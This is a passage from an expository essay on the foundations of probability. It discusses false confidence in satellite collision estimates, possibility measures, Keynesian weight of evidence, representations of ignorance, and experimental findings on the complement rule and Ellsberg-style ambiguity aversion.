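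Both sides can be right about the satellites because they are considering different sets of encounters. If the true relative positions in many encounters are spread evenly over a wide area, and the tracking error is always 200 m, then about one in 200 of the encounters where the estimate is a direct hit ends in a collision, as the posterior implies. But in every encounter that ends in a collision, the analyst was at least 99.5% sure of safety. The theorem concerns the second frequency, since it holds the true position fixed and varies the data.

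*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) says that posteriors are reliable over repeated use if the priors, the probabilities a person holds before seeing the data, match how the true values arise. Fixing the true value at one point amounts to saying that the correct prior puts all its probability there, so any spread-out prior is wrong.

This seems a good answer when there is evidence for the prior, but less good when the prior is only a convention. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the trouble with satellites to using a vague prior on position when the quantity of interest is distance. An even spread over position makes long distances more probable, because the area between 100 m and 200 m from a point is three times the area within 100 m of it. An even spread may be reasonable for real encounters, but in other problems nobody may know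 whether it is.

Cunen and her colleagues instead use a confidence distribution, an additive distribution whose intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. In their simulations of satellites that are only just going to collide, it wrongly gives "no collision" more than 95% in only 5% of cases, however large the tracking error. Additivity alone therefore does not explain the satellite problem, although the theorem implies that such a distribution can still give false confidence in other claims. Strangely, when the estimate is a direct hit, the method's formula gives a collision a confidence of 100%, even if the tracking error is 2,000 m. That may be tolerable in a procedure with a known error rate, but it is hard to accept as a degree of belief.

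Another Bayesian reply is that a 99.5% chance of safety isn't safe enough. According to Hejduk and colleagues, operators usually move a satellite if the probability of a collision is at least 1 in 10,000, and 0.5% is fifty times that. This answers the example, but it fails when tracking is worse. Once the tracking error is above about 1,400 m, the calculated probability stays below 1 in 10,000 whatever the estimate, so the operator would never move the satellite. Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low probability calculated from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe, but they still recommend not moving it, because manoeuvres have their own risks and operators already accept the much larger danger from debris that nobody can track.

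### A method based on possibility

According to the 2014 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, nobody had published an argument that rational degrees of belief must be possibility measures. Statisticians have since found a reason to use possibility measures, at least for drawing conclusions from data. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews a method that gives up additivity to control how often it supports false claims.

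For the satellites, the method works as follows. Take each relative position in turn and suppose it is the true one. Its possibility is the chance that the tracking estimate would then be at least as far from it as the actual estimate is. At a distance of d, this is

π = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

If the estimate is a direct hit, the position at the centre has a possibility of 1, so a collision does too. The nearest positions without a collision are just over 20 m away, and their possibility is exp(−0.005), or 0.995. The necessity of each event is 1 minus the possibility of its negation.

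| | Bayesian probability | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 |
| No collision | 99.5% | 0.995 | 0 |

The support for a collision is the same 0.5% that the Bayesian gets, but "no collision" now has zero support. With worse tracking, the 0.5% shrinks towards zero and the other figure stays at zero, which reflects that the data provide almost no evidence either way.

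"No collision" reaches a necessity of 0.95 only if the estimated distance is at least 510 m. If the satellites are going to collide, the estimate reaches that distance only when it is wrong by at least 490 m, which happens at most 5% of the time. Martin requires this kind of guarantee for every claim. He rejects the objection that false confidence affects only trivial claims, arguing that a region's size does not determine whether it contains the truth and so should not affect how reliable a method is. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) argues that whenever a method produces nested regions, such as confidence sets at different levels, some possibility measure represents them without losing information.

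Meeting this guarantee can require many extra manoeuvres. In the satellite example, the operator must move unless a 95% confidence region around the estimate is clear of the collision zone, which is close to a remedy that Balch proposed. With a tracking error of 2,000 m, the operator would have to move whenever the estimated distance was below about 4.9 km. Hejduk and colleagues tried a similar rule on about 11,000 past encounters involving twelve NASA spacecraft. One day before the closest approach, the rule would have required 335 manoeuvres, compared with 33 under the usual threshold. Three days before, the figures were 378 and 59. Some operators may still prefer to control the rate of missed collisions directly. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with significance tests or confidence intervals for the distance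 between the satellites.

The method Martin reviews also assumes that nobody knows anything about the answer before seeing the data, which he admits is rarely true. Satellite operators know that most close approaches end harmlessly, and a method that leaves this out will raise many false alarms. Anyone who trusts that background knowledge has a reason to use the Bayesian probability. Otherwise, they can use the possibility measure to avoid treating poor tracking as evidence of safety. Martin mentions recent work that extends the method to use partial prior information, which is closer to what operators have.

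## Can one number show how much evidence there is?

In the satellite example, the same 99.5% probability of safety could come from good tracking of a satellite that will pass well clear, or from poor tracking of one that is about to hit. Some critics of one-number belief conclude that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence a person has.

### Peirce's beans and Popper's penny

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in an 1878 article, reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), that a single probability cannot show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone takes a bean at random from a large bag and hides it under a thimble. We try to judge its colour by drawing other beans from the bag, replacing each before drawing the next. After we draw one white bean and one black one, the chance that the hidden bean is black seems about even. After a thousand draws, about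 half of them white, the chance still seems even, but we are far more confident of this. Peirce concluded that to express our state of belief "not one number but two are requisite", one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. He thought the chance of a totally unknown event was "entirely indefinite" rather than even.

He also denied that belief should depend only on the balance of reasons for and against. If the first twenty beans drawn are all black, we will be fairly confident that the hidden one is black too. If we keep drawing until we have 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, black is still twenty ahead, but we will again think the hidden bean is as likely to be white as black.

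Keynes called the second quantity the weight of an argument. In a 1921 chapter, now in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, he wrote that new evidence may raise or lower an argument's probability but always increases its weight. He thought the weights of two arguments could be compared only in some cases. The idea reappears in his economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that in the *General Theory* he warns against relying on "very uncertain" matters and explains in a footnote that he does not mean "very improbable" ones.

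In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper presented the problem as what he called the paradox of ideal evidence. Before anyone has tossed a certain penny, a personalist gives heads on a future toss a probability of 1/2. The personalist then learns that in a million tosses the penny landed heads 500,000 times, give or take 20. The probability of heads on a future toss is still 1/2. But if evidence is irrelevant to a claim whenever it leaves the claim's probability unchanged, the million tosses are irrelevant to how the penny will land next. Popper thought that personalists could avoid the paradox only by adding a second measure, and so giving up the idea that degrees of rational belief lie on a single scale.

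### How the number would move

The statistician Stephen Stigler, in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (2024), replies that Popper criticized a caricature of the Bayesian position. A personalist's opinion about a penny is a probability distribution over its possible biases, and the 1/2 is only the average of that distribution. A million tosses split evenly between heads and tails leave the average at 1/2 but concentrate the distribution tightly around it.

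The Beta distributions make this easy to calculate. Each has two positive numbers, a and b, and gives heads on the next toss a probability of

a / (a + b).

When a Beta(a, b) distribution describes someone's beliefs about a coin's bias, each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which gives every possible bias the same density. Someone who starts there and sees 49 heads and 49 tails ends up with Beta(50, 50).

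| Probability of | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, after seeing one head | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Heads, after seeing ten heads in a row | 0.917 | 0.545 |
| Heads on both of the next two tosses | 0.333 | 0.252 |

Brian Skyrms calls a probability resilient if further evidence would change it very little. Seeing one head changes the first person's probability by 0.167 and the second person's by only 0.005. The uniform distribution also gives correct results for Peirce's beans, with a probability for black of about 0.95 after twenty black beans and about 0.505 after 1,010 black and 990 white.

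Savage made the comparison in the last row of the table in a letter to Popper in March 1958. He might give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin he knew well and for one he hardly knew, but he would give two heads in a row a probability of 1/4 only for the coin he knew well. According to Stigler, Popper did not address this point in his reply and reprinted the paradox essentially unchanged the next year.

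A coin has a bias to be uncertain about, but a question such as whether there was ever life on Mars does not. The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended the idea to such questions. For each number p, he considered the claim that A should have probability p whatever else we learn. If f(p) is the density that a person assigns to these claims, then

P(A) = ∫ p f(p) dp.

For a carefully examined penny, f is concentrated near 1/2. For life on Mars, f may be spread out even if its average is also 1/2. Jaynes's claims are strange because they concern how a reasoner should respond to evidence rather than what happened on Mars, but they do give resilience a place inside the probability calculus.

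This seems a good answer to Popper. The values 0.333 and 0.252 are ordinary probabilities of another event, two heads in a row, so the precise side has not added a second scale. Each column of the table comes from a single probability function that obeys the complement rule. The probability of heads alone cannot show how much evidence there is, but the probabilities of heads and many related events together can show a difference between the two people.

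### What resilience leaves out

Resilience measures how firmly a person holds a probability, which is not quite the same as how much evidence they have. Someone convinced that coins are fair might start with Beta(50, 50) before seeing any tosses. All their probabilities for this coin would match those of the person who had watched 98 tosses. Savage said in a 1957 recording that it would take "tremendous amounts of data" to persuade him of extrasensory perception. His opinion was resilient, but we cannot tell from that alone whether it rested on evidence or temperament.

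The spread of the distribution does not measure Keynes's weight either, because surprising evidence can increase the spread. Suppose a person starts with Beta(1, 19), which gives heads a probability of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.048. If the first toss lands heads, they have more evidence, but the standard deviation rises to 0.063, so they are less sure of the coin's bias.

On a single toss, the difference between the coins gives a person no reason to act differently. A ticket that pays £1 on heads has an expected value of 50p for both coins, so someone who maximises expected value is indifferent between them. Many people would still rather bet on the familiar coin, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resilience cannot justify this preference. A theory that multiplied expected values by some measure of resilience could justify it, but would depart from the standard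 view as much as credal sets do.

Other choices do depend on the difference. A £1 ticket on two heads in a row is worth 33p with the unfamiliar coin and 25p with the familiar one. Suppose a person may watch one toss and then buy a £1 ticket on either side for 50p. With the unfamiliar coin, watching raises the chance of picking the winning side to 2/3, so it is worth about 17p. With the familiar coin, it is worth only half a penny.

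Peirce cared most about long runs of bets, and defenders of the precise view can agree with him about those. In 100 tosses of the unfamiliar coin, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of fewer than 30 heads is about 30%. With the familiar coin, that chance is well under 1%. Someone who wants to avoid large losses therefore has a good reason to prefer the familiar coin for a long series of bets on heads. The precise view can justify gathering evidence and being careful with repeated bets, but it cannot justify paying extra for the familiar coin on one toss.

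### Is a wider range a sign of less evidence?

A credal set can give heads exactly 0.5 for the familiar coin and a wide range for the unfamiliar one, so the difference appears in the belief about a single toss. Walley tentatively suggested measuring weight by the width of this range. In *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, Peden (2018) defends a version that builds on the philosopher Henry Kyburg's work and uses it to answer Popper's paradox. Before any tosses of Popper's penny, the range for heads might be everything from 0 to 1. After the report of a million tosses, the range is much narrower, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval running from about 0.499 to 0.501.

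Width fails as a measure when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a reliable witness who has examined a coin says that its chance of heads is 0.8, and we believe them. Then an equally reliable witness says 0.2. If we keep both possibilities open, our range goes from a single point to everything between 0.2 and 0.8. The weight has increased by Keynes's definition, because we have heard from two witnesses instead of one, but measured by width it has fallen. Dilation, in which a range widens whatever the result of an observation, creates a similar problem.

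A defender could say that width measures how far the evidence settles the question, not how much evidence there is. The two usually increase together as a sample from a single source grows, but the first, though useful, isn't what Keynes meant by weight. A credal set can therefore show that the two coins differ without providing a general measure of the amount of evidence. Keynes doubted that weights are always comparable, which suggests that no single number will provide such a measure.

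### Ignorance without probabilities

The harder case is having no evidence at all. Norton argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that no probability function can represent this state. He starts from the principle of indifference, which he states without mentioning probability: if we have no grounds for preferring one outcome to another, we should believe them equally.

Keynes's example is a man who comes from Ireland, Great Britain or France. Call these A1, A2 and A3. If we know nothing else, indifference gives all three the same value. As Terrence Fine pointed out, ignorance about alternatives extends to their combinations, so "A1 or A2", the British Isles, gets the same value as A3. Writing v for the value,

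v(A1) = v(A3) = v(A1 or A2).

If v is additive, A2 must have the value 0. The same reasoning gives the other two countries the value 0, but the three values must sum to 1.

Norton reaches the same result from negation. Someone who knows nothing about a claim has no more support for it than for its denial, so v(A) = v(not-A) for every claim that could be true or false. Assume also that a claim never has a higher value than anything it implies. Then

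v(A1) ≤ v(A1 or A2) = v(A3) ≤ v(A2 or A3) = v(A1).

The chain begins and ends with the same value, so all the values in it are equal. If there are only two alternatives, a probability of 0.5 for each satisfies the condition on negation, which is why a coin makes the standard view look better than it is. No additive measure satisfies the condition when there are three alternatives. Norton gives every uncertain claim the same value, I, for ignorance.

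*Disbelief as the Dual of Belief* (2007) argues that a low probability cannot stand for ignorance because it already stands for disbelief. By the complement rule, someone who strongly believes A gives not-A a low probability, which represents their disbelief in not-A. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (2014), Benétreau-Dupin illustrates the point with the claim that Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. Spreading probability evenly over 20,000 possible lengths gives this claim a probability of 1/20,000. A person might give an equally low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay for a 1956 film, but only the screenplay claim would be astonishing if it turned out to be true.

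The word count is a weak example of ignorance, though. Someone who knows that thousands of lengths are possible has good reason to bet heavily against any particular one. We can also explain the lack of surprise without a special value for ignorance, since some equally improbable number had to be correct.

Betting also raises a problem for Norton's value I. A ticket on "A1 or A2" pays whenever a ticket on A1 does, and it also pays if A2 is true. Even someone who knows nothing about the man should prefer it at the same price. Norton can answer that I measures evidential support, not the worth of a ticket, but then a person needs something besides I to choose between the two tickets.

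### Wine and water

Defenders of ordinary probability usually reply that we should apply indifference to only one way of dividing up the possibilities. Keynes refused to apply it to two divisions when one merges or splits the alternatives in the other. The statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman recommend using scientific judgement to choose a suitable level of detail. For the traveller, we might choose the three countries and give each a probability of 1/3.

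Norton's strongest case against this reply is a problem from Richard von Mises. A glass contains wine and water, and all we know is that there is at most twice as much of one as of the other. The ratio of wine to water is therefore between 1/2 and 2, and so is the ratio of water to wine. The table shows what happens if we spread probability evenly over different descriptions of the mixture.

| Spread evenly over | More wine than water | At least 1.5 times as much wine as water |
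|---|---|---|
| Ratio of wine to water | 67% | 33% |
| Ratio of water to wine | 33% | 11% |
| Wine's share of the mixture | 50% | 20% |
| Logarithm of either ratio | 50% | 21% |

The two ratios have equal standing, because swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other. No level of detail is more natural for one than for the other. We could require the probabilities to stay the same under the swap, which rules out the first two rows. The other two rows meet this requirement but still differ in the last column.

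Jaynes hoped that enough requirements of this kind would single out one distribution, but Norton shows that the requirements eventually contradict one another. If all we know about a quantity is that it lies between 0 and 1, we can redescribe it in so many equally good ways that no probability distribution stays the same under all of them. In 1973 Jaynes conceded that the wine-and-water problem might leave too much unspecified for any distribution to satisfy every symmetry. He later dismissed "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a problem. Norton considers this dismissal circular.

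The choice of description also affects the precise side's answer to Popper. Peirce pointed out two ways to treat an unknown bag of black and white beans evenly. Someone who takes every proportion of black beans to be equally likely will think another black bean very probable after drawing twenty, but someone who takes every sequence of colours to be equally likely will keep the probability at 1/2 however many beans they have drawn. Indifference alone therefore does not determine how resilient an ignorant person's probabilities should be.

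### Ignorance as a set

Benétreau-Dupin accepts Norton's criticism of a single even distribution but thinks credal sets avoid it. The set of all probability functions gives every uncertain claim the range from 0 to 1, so A1, "A1 or A2" and their negations all have the same range. It also gives the right result for the tickets, because no function in the set gives A1 a higher probability than "A1 or A2".

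Norton objects that ignorance means holding none of the possible beliefs, not all of them at once. Benétreau-Dupin answers that the person's belief consists only of what the functions have in common, like the agreed view of a committee. If the functions have nothing in common, the person has no opinion. This is a good reply, and it also explains how a person can be ignorant about A1 while knowing that "A1 or A2" is no less likely than A1.

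Norton also objects that belief and disbelief should be interchangeable in complete ignorance. Suppose a function in the set gives the three countries 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Swapping every claim with its negation gives them 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, which sum to 2, so the result isn't a probability function and can't be in the set. Benétreau-Dupin would drop this requirement. Norton makes this easier by conceding, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that Walley's pair of lower probability 0 and upper probability 1 is an unobjectionable equivalent of his own value I. He still objects that such theories use additive functions to imitate a logic that isn't additive.

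With the full set, one cannot learn from ordinary evidence, which is a serious practical defect. Benétreau-Dupin therefore prefers sets that represent near-ignorance. One such set has three functions, each giving a different country 0.9 and the other two 0.05. No country is favoured over the others or over its own negation, and evidence can change the probabilities. But A1 now ranges from 0.05 to 0.9 and "A1 or A2" from 0.1 to 0.95, so the ranges no longer meet Norton's requirement that they match. This seems acceptable, since the case for giving the two claims exactly the same value was already weak.

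The same dispute arises over the Doomsday argument, which predicts how many people will ever live. If about 100 billion people have been born so far and we treat our place in the birth order of all humans as random, one standard prior for the total number of people gives a 95% probability that it will be below 2 trillion. Benétreau-Dupin and Norton both think this prediction is too strong to draw from ignorance. A suitable set of infinitely many priors makes no such prediction, because it includes priors that favour ever larger totals.

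### Is anyone completely ignorant?

Another reply is that complete ignorance never occurs, so a theory of belief does not need to represent it. Franklin argues in *Resurrecting Logical Probability* that when people disagree about prior probabilities in real cases, they usually have different background information. Someone who wonders about the man's nationality has probably heard him speak, and someone looking at a glass of wine and water knows how people usually mix drinks.

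*Testing the Multiverse* (2017) claims that "Ignorance is a state of knowledge", which probabilities can describe like any other. If a mysterious box is about to flip a coin, 0.5 is the right probability for heads because we know there are two possibilities and know of nothing that favours either. The paper concedes that this number does not quantify everything we know about the coin. It also accepts that some states of knowledge may be too vague to give any probability, and that nobody has a clear way to tell which ones are.

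Norton's proof concerns complete ignorance, but the wine-and-water problem arises even when we know something. We know exactly what is in the glass and the limits of the mixture, yet the probability that there is more wine than water still depends on how we describe the mixture. For a real drink, Franklin's background information may settle that probability. When it doesn't, a precise believer can choose 0.5 by symmetry for the chance that there is more wine than water. For the chance that there is at least 1.5 times as much wine as water, the believer has to choose between 20%, 21% and many other numbers, with no such symmetry to guide the choice.

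## How people judge and bet on an event and its negation

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people obey the complement rule. The probabilities people state for an event and its negation usually sum to about 1, but the choices they make when betting often don't fit any single probability function.

### Stated probabilities

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an influential account of stated probabilities in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

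P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The judged probability of B is s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), so the judged probabilities of A and B always sum to 1. Additivity fails when there are more possibilities, because people see less support for a broad description than they see in total for its parts when they consider each part separately. For example, "homicide" usually gets less support than the combined support for "homicide by an acquaintance" and "homicide by a stranger".

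Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 students and staff at Stanford about imaginary students, each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants were told one course that a student had taken and judged the probability that the student had a particular major. Each participant answered 16 questions, covering every combination of four courses and four majors. The researchers mixed up the questions and varied the students' names so that participants would not feel obliged to make their answers add up.

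The instructions illustrated the complement rule by explaining that a 35% probability of one major meant a 65% probability of some other major. Even so, only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 1 or less for the four majors. Someone can obey the complement rule and still have a total above 1, for example by giving each major 0.4 and its negation 0.6, for a total of 1.6 across the four majors.

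The totals were higher for courses typical of a social science degree, such as statistics, than for atypical ones, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues explain this by supposing that when the evidence for psychology is strong, people think less carefully about the majors that "not psychology" includes. In their model, "not psychology" gets a fraction w of the combined support for the other three majors, and w falls as the support for psychology, s(psychology), rises. Suppose that w = 1 − 0.1 × s(psychology) and that all four majors have equal support.

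| Support for each major | w | Support for "not psychology" | Probability of psychology | Total for four majors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

Other researchers have found totals above 1 even among physicians and options traders. These results do not support the non-additive theories meant to represent weak evidence. Under a belief function or on Cohen's inductive scale, the support for exclusive possibilities can total less than 1 but never more.

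### Why the two numbers sum to one

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, conclude that judged probabilities sum to more than 1 when people lump several possibilities together, as when they compare one film's chance of an Oscar with the chance that any other nominee wins. Judgements that compare one specific possibility with another typically sum to 1. Brenner and Koehler therefore reject the explanation that people simply exaggerate the probability of whatever they are considering, since that bias would push those sums above 1 as well.

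Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer a different explanation, in which people follow probability theory but have unreliable memories. To estimate the probability of rain, for example, a person counts the remembered days on which it rained. Each time they check a memory, there is a small probability d that they misread a wet day as dry or a dry day as wet. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

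(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P).

With d = 0.1, a proportion of 0.3 produces an average estimate of 0.34, and its complement of 0.7 produces 0.66. The errors cancel, so the averages sum to 1. For n mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, the averages sum to 1 + (n − 2)d, which is 1.2 when n = 4.

In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always 0. Costello and Watts also tested a less obvious prediction of their model, that the errors in people's estimates of these four probabilities should cancel, so the expression should still average 0. In their experiments it averaged very close to 0, although the separate estimates were biased. This is good evidence that noise explains part of the pattern. But noise does not explain why typical courses produced higher totals than atypical ones, unless people also misread their memories more often when the evidence is stronger.

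Some pairs of judgements sum to less than 1. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported such cases in 1999, using questions most people know very little about, such as whether gasoline or alcohol has the higher freezing point. Someone considering gasoline may notice how little evidence there is for it and forget that there is equally little for alcohol. Support theory cannot produce this result if each description keeps the same support in both judgements. The noise model could produce it if people overlook real instances (with probability a) more often than they imagine false ones (with probability b), because the average sum is 1 − a + b.

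People's probabilities for an event and its negation may also sum to 1 partly because of how researchers ask the question. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* argues that asking for a number leads people to divide a 100-point scale between two hypotheses. This draws their attention to the alternative and makes them more likely to weigh the evidence for both sides equally. If so, people may give numbers that obey the complement rule without feeling certainty in the same proportions.

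### Ellsberg's urn

Bets avoid this difficulty because nobody has to state a number. The urn described earlier, with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, comes from a 1961 article by the American economist Daniel Ellsberg. A person chooses between betting on red and betting on blue, then between betting on "not red" and betting on "not blue". Each bet pays £10 if it wins.

| Bet | Pays if the marble is | Winning marbles |
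|---|---|---|
| Red | red | 30 |
| Blue | blue | 0 to 60 |
| Not red | blue or yellow | 60 |
| Not blue | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |

Many people prefer red to blue and also prefer "not red" to "not blue". Both times they choose the bet with a known number of winning marbles. If they prefer whichever bet is more likely to win, their first choice means that

P(red) > P(blue).

Their second choice means that P(not red) > P(not blue), and by the complement rule this becomes

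1 − P(red) > 1 − P(blue), so P(red) < P(blue).

No probability function satisfies both conditions. The first choice makes sense only if the person's expected number of blue marbles is below 30, and the second only if it is above 30. The proof uses the complement rule but not full additivity, so it also rules out some non-additive measures.

Risk aversion does not explain the two choices if people maximise expected utility. A bet that wins £10 with probability p has an expected utility of p × u(£10) + (1 − p) × u(£0), which increases with p for anyone who prefers £10 to nothing. Standard explanations of the paradox rule out risk aversion in this way, although Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, reconsiders whether it could explain the choices. Economists call uncertainty with unknown probabilities "ambiguity" and a preference for known probabilities "ambiguity aversion".

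### Matching an event to a known chance

Ellsberg's choices show that a person departs from a single probability function, but not by how much. To measure this, researchers look for the known chance of winning that the person finds as attractive as a bet on the event. Suppose a bag contains black and white chips in an unknown proportion, and drawing black wins £10. The researcher offers another bet that wins £10 with a known chance, and varies that chance until the person is indifferent between the two bets. Because both bets have the same prize, the result does not depend on how much the person values money.

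If someone matches black to a chance of 0.4 and white also to 0.4, the two chances sum to 0.8. The sum is 1 for a person who is neutral about ambiguity and less than 1 for a person who is averse to it. The shortfall, here 0.2, measures the strength of the aversion.

The shortfall does not show whether the person's beliefs are imprecise. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each colour might simply dislike unknown odds. Alternatively, the person's credence in black might range from l to u, and they might value the bet by giving a weight of α to the lower end and 1 − α to the upper end. The two matched chances then sum to

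1 − (2α − 1)(u − l).

A range from 0.3 to 0.7 with α = 0.75 gives a sum of 0.8. So does a range from 0.4 to 0.6 with α = 1, where the person considers only the worst case. If α is 1/2, the sum is 1 however wide the range is, so someone with imprecise beliefs can bet exactly like someone with a single credence.

### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Hundreds of experiments have used Ellsberg's designs, and most have found ambiguity aversion. According to Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen's review, *Ambiguity attitudes*, some studies found that people match an event with an even chance to a known chance of only about 0.3. If the same holds for its complement, the two matched chances add up to about 0.6.

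In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) found much weaker effects. Each of their 501 participants picked a colour before learning anything about the bets, so the experimenters could not have filled the bag to make that colour lose. Participants then chose whether to draw from a bag with unknown proportions of two or ten colours or from a bag with a known chance of 0.5 or 0.1. Finally, they worked through a list of nine known chances, which gave an estimate of their matched chance. Some groups could win €20, and others could lose it.

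| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Close to neutral | Chose the unknown bag, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, two colours | 39% | 63% | 15% |
| Lose €20, two colours | 48% | 78% | 65% |
| Win €20, ten colours | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| Lose €20, ten colours | 63% | 67% | 28% |

The first row is closest to the usual Ellsberg experiment. Of the 70 people with usable lists, 44 were close to neutral. Of the other 26, 22 chose the known bag and 4 chose the unknown one. The median matched chance was 0.48, which would make the sum for both colours about 0.96, but the list was too coarse to distinguish this from 1 for any one person. People who were not close to neutral tended to avoid ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, but to seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

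Other studies found less ambiguity aversion than economists usually assume. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, classified a large majority of their subjects as neutral, and few as averse or seeking. Many others made choices that fitted no consistent attitude. In 2012 Ken Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve used matched chances for Ellsberg's urn and found that treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted choices better than rival theories did, with ambiguity aversion only a secondary effect. A 2016 study by Voorhoeve and colleagues, *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, found that people who chose consistently were much more likely to be neutral. Unlike Kocher and colleagues, they found that aversion persisted when they described the same bets as losses.

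More recent work uses many choices from each person to separate ambiguity aversion from ordinary inconsistency. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, exactly one of which would pay out each time. The first asset had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Prices changed between choices. Someone who repeatedly bought more of the known asset than of either unknown one, even when an unknown one was cheaper, was making Ellsberg's choices in another form.

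Hardly anyone's choices fitted any theory perfectly, so Dembo and colleagues measured how much of a person's budget they would have to disregard to make the choices fit. A model of ambiguity aversion was the better fit for 43% of people, and a model with equal probabilities for the three assets was the better fit for 45%. In the ambiguity model, people weigh the best and worst cases, and the best-fitting weight α was typically just above 1/2, indicating mild aversion. People's choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those in a similar experiment with three known probabilities. Many of the departures from expected utility therefore have nothing to do with unknown probabilities.

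Researchers have also applied the same method outside the laboratory, to events such as changes in share prices. In the general population, the matched chances for an event and its complement again sum to less than 1 on average, although people differ widely. Ambiguity aversion seems fairly common, but it is usually mild and far from universal.

### Are Ellsberg's choices reasonable?

Ellsberg thought these choices could be defended. He reported that some sophisticated colleagues, including Savage himself, wanted to keep their choices even after reconsidering them in light of Savage's axioms. The natural defence is that the evidence for the two bets differs. In both of Ellsberg's choices, the preferred bet has the higher lower probability in the credal set for this urn: 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue".

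Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, objected in 1961 that a person can get rid of the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin. Suppose they bet on blue if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If there are b blue marbles, their chance of winning is

1/2 × b/90 + 1/2 × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3,

whatever b is. This equals the chance of red, so anyone who can toss a coin and choose between blue and yellow has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red. But the person in Ellsberg's example is offered only a bet on blue, and a defender can say that the coin creates a different and better bet. Raiffa's argument is more effective against experiments in which people choose their own colour, as they did for Kocher and colleagues.

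The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that the choices Ellsberg described are mistakes. Outside the laboratory, a stranger who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents often knows something the other person doesn't, and may have rigged the game, so people sensibly develop a habit of avoiding such bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that subjects carry this habit into experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them, and that treating the choices as rational leads to absurd behaviour over time, such as refusing free information.

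*Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* by Chen provides some support for this explanation. Chen points out that in typical experiments someone else knows the probabilities, and that avoiding bets against better-informed people is reasonable. When he removed this difference in information but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. This is hard to explain if people dislike unknown odds for their own sake.

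Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation fits the results of Kocher and colleagues less well. Participants who picked their own colours still showed mild ambiguity aversion when they could win on one of two colours. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could reply that a habit persists even when there is no reason for it. But people leaned towards the unknown bag when there were ten colours, although fear of a rigged bag should be at least as strong then as with two. Those who defend ambiguity aversion as a cautious response to poor evidence also have to explain this result.

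People's confidence in their own knowledge may also affect how they bet. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on a chance event they thought equally likely, and paid a significant premium to do so. They were choosing the more ambiguous bet, since a judgement about such an event is less certain than the odds of a chance device.

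Some effects may also appear in people's bets but not in their beliefs. In an experiment by Go and Anderson, people ranked how strongly they disbelieved claims about an Ellsberg urn. The paradoxical pattern was much weaker in these ranks than in their bets. This suggests that some people who make Ellsberg's choices do not have beliefs about the marbles that follow the same pattern.

A personalist can accept all these findings, because the complement rule is a norm for credences and not a description of how people think. People's violations of the rule do not refute it, just as widespread mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. For the same reason, the mildness of ambiguity aversion does not show that imprecise beliefs are irrational, and the critics cannot cite Ellsberg's subjects as proof that such beliefs are rational.

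Still, Ellsberg's choices differ somewhat from a mistake in arithmetic. Someone who notices that their probabilities for four majors total 1.6 will probably want to correct them, but some of Ellsberg's colleagues kept their choices even after they understood the conflict. A few economists are a small sample, but their persistence suggests that people disagree partly about whether the norm is right.

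The findings also challenge the idea that bets measure credences. If someone matches black and white to 0.4 each, a personalist could divide both numbers by their sum and report a credence of 0.5 in each colour. But this correction assumes that the person's credences obey the complement rule, which cannot be inferred from the bets alone.

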